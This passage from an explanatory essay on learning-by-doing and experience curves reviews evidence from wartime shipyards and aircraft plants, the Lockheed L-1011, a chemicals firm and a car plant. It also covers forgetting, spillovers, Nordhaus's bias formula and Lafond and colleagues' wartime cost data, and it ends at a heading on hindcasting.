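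Ilzetzki also checked whether Thompson's explanation applied to aircraft. He measured capital mainly by the floor space in use, which is crude, but the government had also recorded each plant investment above $25,000. Including each plant's cumulative spending on equipment barely changed his results. Across the industry, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold from January 1942, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold. Capital deepening therefore seems to have mattered less in aircraft plants than in the shipyards. He found that floor space lagged spending on buildings by about nine months, so counting an investment as soon as a firm pays for it will often date its effect too early.

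This design partly answers the argument that experience is hidden in capital. Demand came from outside the plant, so the gains cannot simply reflect good plants winning more orders. But plants that received more orders also gained more experience, which may have led to some of their new methods. Ilzetzki cites historians who trace many of these methods to the car industry, which had used mass production for decades. If they are right, aircraft makers were under pressure to use knowledge that others had acquired long before.

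Ilzetzki also could not fully separate current from cumulative output. When he held current production constant, the effect of experience faded quickly, but he says plants could have learned and then forgotten. The comparison between busy and less busy plants is also open to doubt, because plants were not assigned to these groups at random and the busy ones were older. In the appendix to the 2024 published version, the extra gain in busy plants remains after he allows for plant age, but the instrument becomes very weak in that test, so it provides little evidence. In *Discussion* (2021), a comment on an early draft, Chodorow-Reich pointed out that very tight labour markets are rare. The finding may therefore not apply to an industry with spare workers and machines.

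### Research in a chemicals company

The wartime studies infer what managers were responding to from dates, output and orders. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, had more direct evidence, because a large American company gave them detailed cost and research records and its staff helped interpret them. They fitted ordinary learning curves to 221 specialty chemicals and examined why costs fell faster for some than for others.

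Costs followed experience most closely for products on which the company had carried out specific projects, above all process research, which looks for cheaper ways to make an existing product. If the reply about embodied experience were right, production would have suggested these projects or supplied the knowledge for them. Sinclair and colleagues found that it generally had done neither.

Cumulative output still predicted cost because it was related to how much the company expected to sell in future. Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and would save 10 cents per kilogram. It is worth doing only if the company expects to make more than a million kilograms afterwards. A chemical that has sold well for years is more likely to reach that volume than one that has sold poorly. The company therefore does the research on its big sellers, their costs fall, and a chart of cost against cumulative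 output shows a learning curve even if nobody in the factory has learned anything.

This is the most direct evidence against the reply, because it concerns where the projects came from. But it covers a single firm in one industry, and "generally" allows that some projects may have begun on the factory floor. Chemical plants also use far less assembly labour than wartime shipyards or bomber factories did, so production workers probably had less to learn. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much of Boeing's gain came from practice.

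The mechanism resembles the one at Calship, where the Commission paid for new workshops and welding equipment on the day it ordered another 109 ships. In both cases the prospect of future output justified spending that later lowered costs, and cumulative output rose afterwards as manufacturers filled the orders. A government that hopes to make a product cheaper in this way would do better to commit to years of purchases than to place one large order, which would add just as much to cumulative output but give the manufacturer much less reason to buy machinery or start a research project.

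## Forgetting, disruption and learning between plants

A single large order also leaves the factory idle once it has delivered the last unit. If the plant reopened five years later, most of the workforce would have gone and new people would have to learn the job, so few factory managers would expect it to need the same labour per unit as on the day it closed. Wright's formula predicts that it would, because cumulative output never falls.

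### The retention factor

The usual way to allow for such losses is to replace cumulative output with a stock that shrinks:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of month t (K no longer stands for capital), and q(t) is the plant's output in that month. The retention factor, λ, is the share of last month's stock that still counts this month. If λ is 1, the plant forgets nothing and K is cumulative output. If λ is lower, each unit counts for less as it ages, so a ship delivered n months ago counts as λ^n of a ship. The analyst replaces Z with K in the learning curve and finds the λ that best fits the records.

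In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this equation to 13 Liberty yards and estimated λ at about 0.75 a month. At that rate a yard loses a quarter of its stock every month, and after a year without production it has 3.2% left (0.75^12). The table gives the same calculation for slower rates of forgetting, including the 0.96 that a later study found for an airliner.

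| λ per month | Stock left after a year without production | Time to lose half the stock | Largest stock at steady output | Labour per unit after the year, at a learning rate of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 2.4 months | 4 months' output | 3 times as much |
| 0.90 | 28% | 6.6 months | 10 months' output | 50% more |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17 months | 25 months' output | 17% more |
| 0.99 | 89% | 5.7 years | 100 months' output | 4% more |

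Hours triple in the first row because the stock halves five times, and each halving raises hours by a quarter. The four largest Liberty yards cut their hours to 37% of the starting level, so at λ = 0.75 a year's closure would have brought hours roughly back to where they started. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because the estimate comes from yards that were busy for most of the war.

The fourth column follows from the equation too. At steady output the stock stops growing once the monthly loss equals the monthly output, which happens at K = q/(1−λ). A yard that delivers 10 ships a month with λ at 0.75 can never have a stock of more than 40 ships. After a year it is already at 38.7, and during the second year its hours per ship fall by only about 1%, whereas the ordinary curve would give another 20%. Hours per ship therefore reach a plateau, and a plant can get below it only by producing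 faster. Under the equation, hours per aircraft would also rise whenever a plant slowed down, as they did at Boeing in 1944, though Mishina explained that rise without forgetting.

### Why the shipyard estimates disagree

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting from primary records at the National Archives. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. By his estimates, a closed yard would have kept most of its gains for years.

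Two careful studies of the same programme can disagree this much because very little of a yard's history provides evidence about λ. Suppose output grows by 10% every month. Cumulative output is then always 11 times the current month's output. With λ at 0.75, K is always 3.14 times the current month's output, or 29% of cumulative output. Multiplying experience by a constant changes the estimated cost of the first unit but not the slope. While its output grows at this steady rate, a yard that forgets a quarter of its stock every month therefore has the same learning rate as a yard that forgets nothing.

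Evidence about λ has to come from the months when growth slowed or output fell, when other conditions were also changing. Some yards, for example, were moving from Liberty ships to other vessels. An analyst who counted only the Liberties would see output collapse. Hours per ship might rise at the same time because two designs now shared the same cranes and workshops, and an analyst fitting the equation would attribute the rise to forgetting.

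The assumed shape of the curve can also distort estimates of forgetting. Yard D's hours, for example, stopped falling late in its run. The ordinary learning curve has no floor, so it can match a plateau only with λ below 1. A curve with a floor would fit just as well without any forgetting. Leaving out machinery, which Thompson had already found to be a serious omission, could have a similar effect, because hours fall more slowly once a yard stops adding cranes.

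Thompson's records allowed him to control for the mix of ships, try other forms of the curve and examine labour turnover. His estimate is therefore the better one for the Liberty yards, and it makes 0.75 look much too low. It is weaker evidence about factories in general, because it is hard to measure the effect of idleness in a yard that is never idle.

### The airliner that got harder to build

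Makers of commercial aircraft do not get such steady orders. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's data on the direct labour hours for almost every L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner that the company built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed made only 250, and output swung between 4 and 42 a year as the airline business boomed and slumped.

Hours per aircraft fell in the usual way until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose to a second peak at the 181st, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. A learning curve fitted to the first 112 aircraft gives a learning rate of 30% and fits closely. Fitted to all 238 aircraft with complete records, it gives 18% and fits badly, because the curve cannot fall and then rise.

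When Benkard let the stock of experience shrink, the equation's unexplained variation fell by roughly four-fifths. Productivity might also have driven orders, as in Ilzetzki's aircraft plants, so Benkard used instrumental variables such as world GDP and the prices of oil and aluminium.

His main estimate of λ is 0.96 a month, so 61% of the stock survives a year. The learning rate rises to 36%, which is not comparable with the 30% above because it is the fall in hours when the *remaining* stock doubles, which is much harder to achieve than doubling cumulative output. At a steady 20 aircraft a year, the stock could never exceed about 41 aircraft. In Benkard's simulations, building a single model at 40 a year instead of 20 takes 13% less labour per aircraft. In the ordinary learning curve, the pace of production doesn't affect average labour per aircraft.

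Benkard also points out why forgetting had not shown up in military records. When production runs smoothly, the same data might fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. A planner who uses the wrong pair will still make good forecasts until orders become irregular.

He uses "forgetting" loosely, since no individual has to forget anything. Lockheed's contract with the machinists' union let senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs. One opening could move up to ten people into unfamiliar work. After a slump, the company often could not rehire the workers it had let go and had to train new ones. Workers also spent up to four weeks on a single assembly, so some rarely repeated a task.

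### A new model on the same line

The L-1011 came in four models. Three shared a fuselage and differed mainly in engines, fuel tanks and landing gear. The fourth, the -500, which Lockheed introduced in 1978, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment and galley. Benkard therefore gave each group its own stock of experience. For the standard models, written A, with the -500 written B, it is in essence

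K_A(t) = λK_A(t−1) + q_A(t) + θq_B(t)

and the equation for the -500 swaps A and B. The new term, θ, is the share of experience on one model that counts towards the other. At θ = 1 the transfer is complete, and at θ = 0 each model starts from nothing.

Benkard estimated θ at 0.70. The first -500 therefore needed about 25% more labour than another standard aircraft would have, and a line that built equal numbers of both would have kept needing about 11% more per aircraft than a line that built only one version. θ was his least stable estimate, ranging up to 0.79 when he added other variables, though the conclusion stayed much the same.

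Leaving out the new model would also have inflated the estimate of forgetting. Without θ, Benkard's λ is 0.952, so the plant loses 45% of its stock of experience in a year, compared with 39% when θ is included. The -500 arrived just as hours were rising for other reasons, so omitting it would have attributed some of the extra hours needed to build a new product to lost knowledge.

Benkard argued that 0.70 is an upper limit on transfer between separate aircraft programmes, which have less in common than two versions of the same airliner. This matters for trade policy because the European Union defended its subsidies to Airbus partly by arguing that American firms' military contracts subsidised their airliners, an argument that holds only if much of the experience carries over from one programme to another.

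### Strikes and shortages

Costs can also rise because something disrupts the work, even though everyone still knows how to do it. In that case, costs should return to their old level soon after the missing parts or people come back. Recovery from forgetting takes much longer because the plant has to rebuild its stock of knowledge by producing.

Lockheed's machinists struck for the last three months of 1977, and Benkard considered whether the strike could explain the rise in hours. The aircraft on the line during the strike were roughly the 148th to the 150th, at the beginning of the rise, and hours peaked more than two years later. When he added the strike to his equations, it explained almost nothing.

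*Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) also argues against Benkard's explanation, using evidence from strikes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80, a smaller airliner, as economists at McDonnell Douglas. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes their comparison of costs before and after strikes on the MD-80 and the L-1011. Supervisors and managers keep working during a strike and take over jobs on the line, so any lasting damage would have to come from the production workers' time away. On both aircraft, costs rose slightly around the strike and soon returned to normal.

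How much this proves depends on which rate of forgetting is in dispute. If a line stopped completely for three months, λ = 0.75 and a learning rate of 20% would imply 32% more labour per aircraft when it restarted. A slight rise rules out forgetting that fast. Benkard's estimates imply a rise of about 8%, which is close to slight, but it should also fade slowly. A line that had been running steadily before the stoppage would still need nearly 7% more labour four months after restarting.

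The records of another large aircraft plant suggest a quicker recovery. Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski (1999), in *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?*, used 18 years of monthly data and found that strikes and slowdowns greatly reduced productivity while they lasted, but that it returned to its earlier level within one to four months.

But strikers come back, so a strike tests only whether people get worse at a job when they don't do it for a few months. They seem to get slightly worse. Benkard explains forgetting mainly by layoffs and reshuffling, which move experienced workers into different jobs or out of the company. Strikes are therefore strong evidence against rapid forgetting through idleness, but they are little help in measuring the experience lost when workers leave or change jobs.

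The more damaging criticism concerns disruptions that Benkard could not measure. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. When an aircraft is grounded, the airline may demand a replacement part at once, and the manufacturer takes it from an unfinished aircraft on the line. Their model followed actual costs closely without relying on forgetting. It did so even during a period when costs rose as McDonnell Douglas increased output to meet new orders, the same pattern Benkard had found at Lockheed.

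Their evidence for the L-1011 itself was weaker because they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute. Including it reduced the estimated role of forgetting but did not eliminate it. This suggests that 0.96 is a low estimate for λ at Lockheed, and that some of the 39% yearly loss came from late parts and unfinished work rather than forgetting.

Disruption can also come from outside the plant. *The Cost of Upstream Strikes* describes an aircraft plant affected by a strike at a supplier. The plant's own workers, mostly members of a different union, did not strike, but mass layoffs began there 26 days later. Assembly costs rose by 47% during the strike and stayed high for months afterwards. Low inventories of parts, which normally save money, left the plant more exposed. The slow recovery is hard to attribute to one cause, because the plant had lost both its supply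 of parts and, for a time, many of its workers.

### Two shifts in a car plant

When workers leave, a plant loses much of its experience if that experience is held by the workers, but little if it is built into the tools, the procedures and the layout of the line.

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) studied this directly in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*. They followed nearly 200,000 cars through an American company's assembly plant over one model year, with records of several hundred operations on each car. The company had just redesigned the car and reorganised the line, so everyone started more or less afresh. The plant's equipment then stayed essentially fixed, so Thompson's objection about machinery does not apply.

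They measured defects rather than cost, because changes in demand and holidays strongly affected the speed of the line and therefore cost. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year. They fell by about 19% with each doubling of cumulative output, close to the familiar rate for labour hours. A time trend did not account for the fall.

Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first. If the plant's experience had resided in the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started at around 70 defects per car. Instead, it began at or below the first shift's current rate and averaged 5 to 10% fewer defects over the year. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of what the plant had learned was in its organisation and equipment. Even large changes in absenteeism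 made only a modest difference to defects, which supports this conclusion. The researchers could not rule out that the first shift had taught the second everything in a week, but teaching alone would not explain why the second shift had fewer defects.

However, the first shift's defects were about 15% higher while the second shift was building up to full production, possibly because the staff who had been fixing its problems were busy elsewhere. The effect was statistically clear only in the daily data.

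New versions of the car disrupted production much more than new workers did. The plant introduced a second model 17 weeks into production, and its defect rate started well above the first model's and took four weeks to fall to the same level. A third model followed 13 weeks later, and its defect rate never fell to theirs. Over the last 12 weeks of the year, it averaged about 16 defects per car, against about 8 for each of the others.

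The launches also affected cars the plant already knew how to build. The first model's defects rose by less than 10% when the second arrived and by almost 30% when the third did. The third was a specialised version of the first, so its problems probably took up the same people's time. Nobody had forgotten how to build the first model, though an analyst who saw only its defect rate might have concluded that they had.

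The plant also shows how easily the forgetting equation produces a low λ. Levitt and colleagues estimated that the plant lost 3 to 7% of its stock each week, equivalent to a monthly λ of about 0.72 to 0.86, which is in the same range as the old estimate for the Liberty yards. Yet adding forgetting barely improved the fit. The plant had been growing for part of the year and running steadily for most of the rest, the kind of history from which λ is hardest to estimate. The loss may not have been zero, since defects were higher on Mondays, but weekends could raise defects for several reasons other than forgetting.

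In *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) found no evidence of forgetting in ten years of weekly records from a maker of high-technology hardware. Two of the team, Argote and Epple, had worked on the original Liberty estimate. The team also noted that workers sometimes apply habits from one product to another where those habits are wrong, and that an analyst who does not allow for this may mistake it for forgetting.

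The factory they studied gained from building several generations of its main product at once, because lessons from the older ones carried over quickly to the newer. It had no measurable gain from building unrelated products, and special versions for individual buyers lowered productivity. New models caused setbacks for the L-1011 and the car plant, so variety can help or hurt learning. The effect seems to depend on how much of the work stays the same, and whether the plant is debugging the new version while trying to build the old one.

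Benkard guesses that forgetting matters where work is labour-intensive, individual workers do the learning and turnover is high. Building an airliner, which takes hundreds of thousands of hours of hand assembly, fits that description much better than a car assembly line that records the torque on each bolt. Nobody has tested the guess properly, but it would explain most of the disagreement between these studies.

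### What yards learned from each other

A plant might also gain from other plants' experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that Liberty yards that started later began with higher productivity than the early yards had at their own start. Once a yard was in production, it gained little from what the others were doing.

That pattern makes sense if experience transfers best in a form that a new yard can adopt all at once, such as corrected plans, a better layout or managers from an older yard. Changing a yard already working at full speed is much harder. But part of the late starters' advantage may not be learning. They could order welding equipment and large cranes from the beginning, and without good capital records, the resulting gain in starting productivity would look like a spillover.

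Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, returned to the question with a new data set on wartime shipbuilding. They found that spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than a yard's own learning, although only a small share of one yard's output counted as experience for another. This share plays the same role between yards as θ does between models of the L-1011.

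Both results can hold because there were many yards. The 16 Liberty yards built 2,699 ships, or about 169 each. If a ship built elsewhere counted for only a tenth as much as one built at home, the 2,530 ships from the other 15 yards would still be equivalent to 253 of an average yard's own, more than the 169 it built. Some spillovers also stay within a single yard, when a crew that has built one type of ship moves on to another.

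If a firm's experience mostly helps its competitors, the firm has too little reason to build up production early, and a government has a case for subsidizing it. Thornton and Thompson concluded that this problem may have been modest in shipbuilding. Their estimate of how much yards learned from each other is uncertain, because the other yards' combined output rose steadily with time, and gains that all the yards would have made anyway can easily be mistaken for the effect of that output.

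A learning curve fitted to one plant assumes that the plant learns nothing from other producers' output, while an industry-wide experience curve assumes that a yard in California learns as much from a ship built in Maine as from one it built itself. The shipyard evidence favours the plant's own curve for yards already operating, and the industry curve for yards that have not yet opened.

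## The war as a natural experiment

A close fit between cost and experience doesn't show how much ordering more ships would lower the cost of the next one, whether a forecaster counts one yard's ships or every yard's. In the invented solar industry, research alone lowered the cost, so experience caused none of the decline. In most real industries, experience probably causes some of the decline and other things cause the rest. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out how much the fitted slope overstates the effect of experience in such cases.

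### Nordhaus's formula

The model has one equation for cost and one for demand:

c = c1 × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Q = D × c^(−ε) × e^(dt)

The cost equation is Wright's law with a time trend added. Cost falls as experience Z grows, and it also falls at a continuous rate a per year regardless of output. In the demand equation, Q is yearly output and D is a constant. Demand grows at a rate d per year for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising population and incomes. The elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Price moves in step with cost.

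Suppose output has grown steadily for so long that cumulative output is growing at the same rate, g, and let p be the rate at which cost falls. The two equations become

p = a + bg

g = d + εp

Faster growth lowers cost, and lower cost speeds up growth, which is the reverse causality that makes learning curves hard to interpret. Solving the pair gives

p = (a + bd) / (1 − bε)

g = (aε + d) / (1 − bε)

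On logarithmic axes, the slope of cost against experience is −p/g. The denominators cancel, so the slope is

−(a + bd) / (aε + d)

An analyst who fits an ordinary experience curve gets this number and reads it as −b.

A product might have a time trend of 0.05, a true exponent of 0.2, and demand that grows at 0.2 a year regardless of price (ε = 0). Experience then grows at 0.2 a year, and cost falls at 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09. The fitted slope is −0.09/0.2 = −0.45, which implies a learning rate of 27% when the true rate is 13%. The error would not be visible on the chart, because the points lie on a perfectly straight line.

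Nordhaus's own example uses slower growth, with demand growing 4% a year, a time trend of 1% and an elasticity of 1. With no learning, the fitted exponent is still 0.2, which would imply a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25, the fitted one is 0.4.

If the time trend a is zero, the slope is exactly −b however strongly customers respond to price, so reverse causality alone causes no distortion in this model. If a is positive, the fitted slope is too steep whenever bε is below 1. If bε is above 1, each price cut would bring in enough sales to cause a still larger price cut, and the model has no steady growth path. In the first example, price-sensitive demand makes the error smaller. An elasticity of 1 would lower the apparent learning rate from 27% to 22%, because the extra sales spread the price decline from the time trend over more doublings.

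The formula also explains the solar example, where b and d are both zero and the slope reduces to −1/ε. A 20% price cut doubled sales, so the elasticity was about 3.1 and the slope was −1/3.1, or about −0.32. That slope corresponds to the familiar 20% learning rate, which in this example came from how customers responded to price.

Slow-growing products should instead have very large fitted exponents, because when ε is zero the fitted exponent is b + a/d, which becomes very large as d approaches zero. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that milk, whose output hardly grows, has a very large experience exponent. The cost of milk more likely fell over the years for reasons other than practice than because dairies learn unusually fast from each extra litre.

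Nordhaus was worried about the models economists use to plan energy and climate policy. Many of these choose technologies by cost, and they credit each unit built today with the savings it brings to later units. An exaggerated learning rate exaggerates those savings, so a model favours the technologies with the most exaggerated rates.

### Why adding the date rarely helps

When experience grows steadily, a regression on both experience and the date can't separate their effects on cost. In the first example, cost falls at 0.09 a year and experience grows at 0.2, so any time trend a and experience exponent b that satisfy a + 0.2b = 0.09 fit every point perfectly. The true pair, 0.05 and 0.2, fits no better than 0.09 and 0, or 0 and 0.45. All three pairs give the same forecast as long as experience keeps growing at that rate. But if a government orders enough extra units to double experience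 overnight, they predict falls in cost of 13%, zero and 27%.

Real output does not grow at a perfectly constant rate, but experience grows more smoothly because it is the sum of everything made so far. Lafond and colleagues give the example of Army Air Forces purchases between January 1942 and January 1944, when output was growing roughly exponentially. The standard deviation of the monthly growth rate was about 4.7 percentage points for output but only about 0.6 for experience. Even a period of rapid wartime expansion therefore provides little variation in the growth of experience from which to estimate its effect.

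Nordhaus tried the remedy, adding a time trend, on data for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2007. Experience alone gave an exponent of 0.28, or a learning rate of about 18%. With the time trend, the exponent rose to 2.1, which implies that cost falls 77% with each doubling. Productivity grew about 1% a year, so the time trend must have been strongly negative, implying that without learning the economy would have become about 7% less productive every year.

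He then fitted a curve to each of 34 industries. When the curves included only experience, just four industries had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. Adding a time trend changed the estimates so much that they had almost no correlation with the first set (0.009).

### Orders set by need

What's New Under the Sun describes an experiment that would settle whether raising output lowers costs. Researchers would choose technologies at random, raise output of some of them enormously and at different speeds, later cut it to very little, and compare their costs with those of the technologies left alone. Nobody will run this experiment, but the war came fairly close. The US Army had fewer than 190,000 men in September 1939, and defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Output then levelled off and fell, so experience kept growing but much more slowly,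 while time passed at the same rate.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why the drop in output is useful. Ford began making it in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had collapsed by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but labour per car kept falling more or less continuously. Boeing's B-17 plant, by contrast, stopped improving when output fell. The M-20's continued improvement does not fit Mishina's idea of learning by stretching, since Ford set no new output record after September 1943.

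The other requirement is that cost did not determine orders. In 1940, officials had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. The War Production Board's list of March 1942 had three, in order: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities free for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. An Army review board wrote the next year that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

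This argument is strong for the total size of the programme and weaker for individual plants. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier who performed well could expect more orders, a problem Ilzetzki also found in aircraft plants. Lafond and colleagues mostly compare each product with its own previous months, so a plant that was always efficient does not bias their estimates, but a plant that won orders because it was improving unusually fast would.

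Plants were also working close to capacity, so falling costs could raise output in another way. If a plant has a fixed workforce, a 1% fall in hours per aircraft lets it build about 1% more aircraft. In Nordhaus's equations, this has the same effect as a demand elasticity of 1, even though the customer does not care about the price. The resulting bias is probably modest once a plant is well into its run, because one good month adds little to cumulative output. Ilzetzki avoided both problems by predicting each line's orders from other plants' output, but his data cover only aircraft.

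### Three sets of records

Lafond and colleagues assembled three collections of data. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or plants: 124 series for aircraft, five for ships from Searle's study, and 23 from Ford's archives, mostly for vehicles and engines. The second covers total cost for 523 products, from bombers to clothing. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook at the US National Archives. The handbook gives an early and a late figure for each product, often for August 1942 and August 1945. The third has ten monthly indices of War Department contract prices, for the whole department and its branches.

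They modeled the monthly change in cost as a function of the growth of experience plus a constant, which is the time trend. The table gives the results from their 2020 working paper, with learning rates calculated from the exponents. All growth rates are monthly.

| Records | Fall in cost | Growth of experience | Experience exponent | Learning rate | Time trend | Time trend's share of the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
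| Labour hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Product costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

For labour hours, the monthly change was 6.6%. Experience accounts for 0.217 × 20.1%, or 4.4%, and the time trend for the other 2.2%, a third of the total. (The shares in the other rows come from unrounded figures.) Monthly output had almost no effect in any of the three collections once the equation included experience and time. That counts against economies of scale as an explanation, although it does not test learning by stretching, which depends on the highest rate a plant has reached.

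In the version published in 2022, Lafond and colleagues again concluded that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". Its *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) gives the same exponent and the same one-third share for labour hours.

The estimated learning rate for labour is the classic 20% when experience is the only explanatory variable, and 14% when a time trend is included. The rate is 4% for total costs and 7% for contract prices. The gap arises partly because aircraft, which improved very quickly, dominate the labour data. Capital deepening may also contribute, since it lowers hours per unit by more than it lowers total cost. Someone forecasting a product's cost should not start from the 20% that wartime planners used for labour.

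It is also unclear what the time trend represents. It cannot be a general improvement in American industry, because manufacturing productivity fell during the war, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Munitions makers may have shared gains unrelated to how many units each had made, such as better supplies of materials or methods borrowed from the car industry. Lafond and colleagues were also not sure whether the handbook had already adjusted its dollar costs for inflation. When they added an index of producer prices as a check, the estimate for experience barely changed but the time trend vanished, and higher prices appeared to reduce the cost of munitions, which makes no sense. Each product has only two observations, often on the same two dates as other products, so the data cannot be used to separate the effects of things that rose together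 during the war.

### How firm the split is

The time trend's one-third share of the fall in labour hours depends on the method. Lafond and colleagues preferred to compare each month with the one before. Another standard method compares each month with the product's average over its whole run. In their results, this second method gives an exponent of 0.304 and a time trend of only 0.4% a month, which is about 6% of the average monthly fall of 6.6%. They had a good reason for their choice, since the second method's errors persist from month to month, but the gap between 6% and 33% is large.

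Another check, which corrects for errors in monthly output counts, moves the answer the other way. If a clerk records too many aircraft in a month, hours per aircraft look too low and experience looks too high, which resembles learning. Using the previous month's experience avoids this problem. The exponent then halves to 0.109, the time trend rises to 3.6% a month, and the trend's share becomes about 55%. This version may understate the effect of experience because it ignores what a plant learned during the current month. A different correction for the same problem left the exponent at about 0.21. Across all these versions, the learning rate for labour ranges from 7% to 19%.

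Forgetting matters less than one might expect. When Lafond and colleagues let experience decay, the labour data fitted best with a retention factor of 0.91 a month, which leaves about a third of the stock of experience after a year. The time trend's share rose from 33% to 46%, but the fit improved very little, so there is only weak reason to prefer that version.

The constant time trend is an assumption too. A plant that makes ten units a month doubles its experience in the second month and adds 8% in the thirteenth, so experience grows fastest in percentage terms at the start. Any gain that comes early in a production run therefore looks like an effect of experience, including any gain from the cranes and workshops that Thompson found arriving at Calship in its first year. Lafond and colleagues replaced the steady trend with a separate effect for each calendar month and got nearly the same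 exponent. The monthly effects account for events that affected every manufacturer at the same time, but not for machinery that arrived when each plant was new.

#### Guesses about earlier experience

To calculate how quickly experience grew, the researchers needed to know how much existed at the start, but most products have no record of it. Suppose a plant increases its total output from 10 units to 1,000. If nobody else has made the product, experience has doubled 6.6 times. If other factories had already made 2,000 units, experience has grown from 2,010 units to 3,000, which is 0.6 of a doubling. The same fall in cost would then imply a learning rate many times higher.

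Lafond and colleagues estimated prior experience for broad categories of product as a fraction of American wartime production. For aircraft the fraction is about 0.2, because manufacturers built some 62,000 before the war and 296,000 during it. The researchers applied the same fraction to every model, so the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter with a wartime production of 680, starts with a notional 136 already built. A model's estimated prior experience therefore rises with its wartime production.

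Some of the fractions are closer to guesses. For clothing, the available figures on coats and suits gave 0.41, but the researchers considered that too low and used 1. For two branches of the Army, they chose values "somewhat arbitrarily". To test how much this mattered, they doubled and halved all the fractions together, and the main conclusion held. If the true fractions were 20 times smaller, the time trend would account for the entire fall in contract prices. They think it highly unlikely that all their estimates are off by more than a factor of five, which seems fair, though those for individual products could be much further off.

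They made no such correction for the labour data in the main results. When they tried one, the estimates for individual products became less stable. The correlation between a product's exponent with and without a time trend fell from 0.37 to 0.16. Both figures are well above Nordhaus's 0.009, so the war does help, but both are too low to trust the estimate for any single product.

#### Contract prices and missing research

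The contract prices are the weakest of the three collections. Prices for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, rose during the war, and Lafond and colleagues left them out of the main regression along with the overall totals. When the remaining seven series are fitted separately with a time trend, none shows a statistically significant effect of experience, and in the estimates for medical and chemical supplies, more experience goes with higher prices.

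Pooling the seven gives the exponent of 0.106 in the table, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This estimate also assumes that every branch has the same time trend. When the researchers let the trends differ, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate. The same test left the estimate from the labour data almost unchanged, at 0.210. The contract prices are therefore compatible with the overall conclusion but add very little support to it.

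Research spending grew very fast during the war, but none of the collections records it by product. If research lowered costs and rose along with output, the estimates would attribute some of its effect to experience and some to the time trend. Lafond and colleagues doubt that this drives their results, because military research mostly aimed at better weapons, which often cost more to build. Their experience variable also stands for anything else that grew along with a product's output, including machinery and process improvements. They do not claim to know which of these lowered costs.

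### What "roughly half" means for a new technology

The war evidence, unlike ordinary learning curves, supports the claim that extra output causes costs to fall. Governments ordered more weapons because they needed them, and part of the fall in cost followed from the extra output. The labour data provide the best evidence, since the effect of experience there holds up under every check, though its size varies. A subsidy that increases production of a new technology will therefore probably lower its cost, but usually by less than the historical curve suggests.

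Suppose a new battery has had a learning rate of 20%, but only half of the decline in cost came from experience. The true exponent is then about 0.16 and the true learning rate about 10%. A government that pays for five quick doublings of output, expecting the cost to fall from 100 to 33, would see it fall only to about 57. The old curve might still give a good forecast for a company that expects output to keep growing at its usual speed, because the rest of the decline would continue over time as before.

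But the one-half share can't be assumed for other technologies, because it depends on how fast experience was growing. With a time trend of 0.05 a year and an exponent of 0.2, the time trend causes 56% of the decline if experience grows at 0.2 a year. With the same time trend and exponent, its share falls to 26% if experience doubles every year and rises to 83% if experience grows at 0.05 a year. In the labour data, experience doubled about every three and a half months, a pace few civilian products approach, and this may be one reason why experience has its largest share there.

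Products also vary widely. Lafond and colleagues advise governments to check that a product's cost has historically fallen with experience before they subsidise it. This is a sensible way to rule out bad candidates, such as the Quartermaster's clothing, but it can't identify good ones, because steady growth in production produces a convincing curve whether or not experience caused the fall in cost.

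The wartime products were also unusual in keeping nearly the same design for years. Aircraft factories built a standard model and sent it to separate centres that fitted the latest weapons, so most design changes happened outside the factories. A modern experience curve for solar panels or computer chips spans many generations of design, and some of the largest savings come when manufacturers switch methods. What's New Under the Sun concludes that learning by doing can be expected to improve a process that stays broadly the same, but should not be counted on to produce a completely new one. Lafond and colleagues conclude from the size of the time trend that a government trying to make a technology cheaper should also fund research and the wider system that produces new ideas.

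## How well experience curves forecast other technologies

A company that plans to sell electric trucks in ten years needs to know what batteries will cost by then and how far off that estimate might be. It doesn't need to know why batteries get cheaper, as long as whatever has been lowering their cost continues. The useful test of an experience curve is therefore how accurate its forecasts have been.

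### Hindcasting

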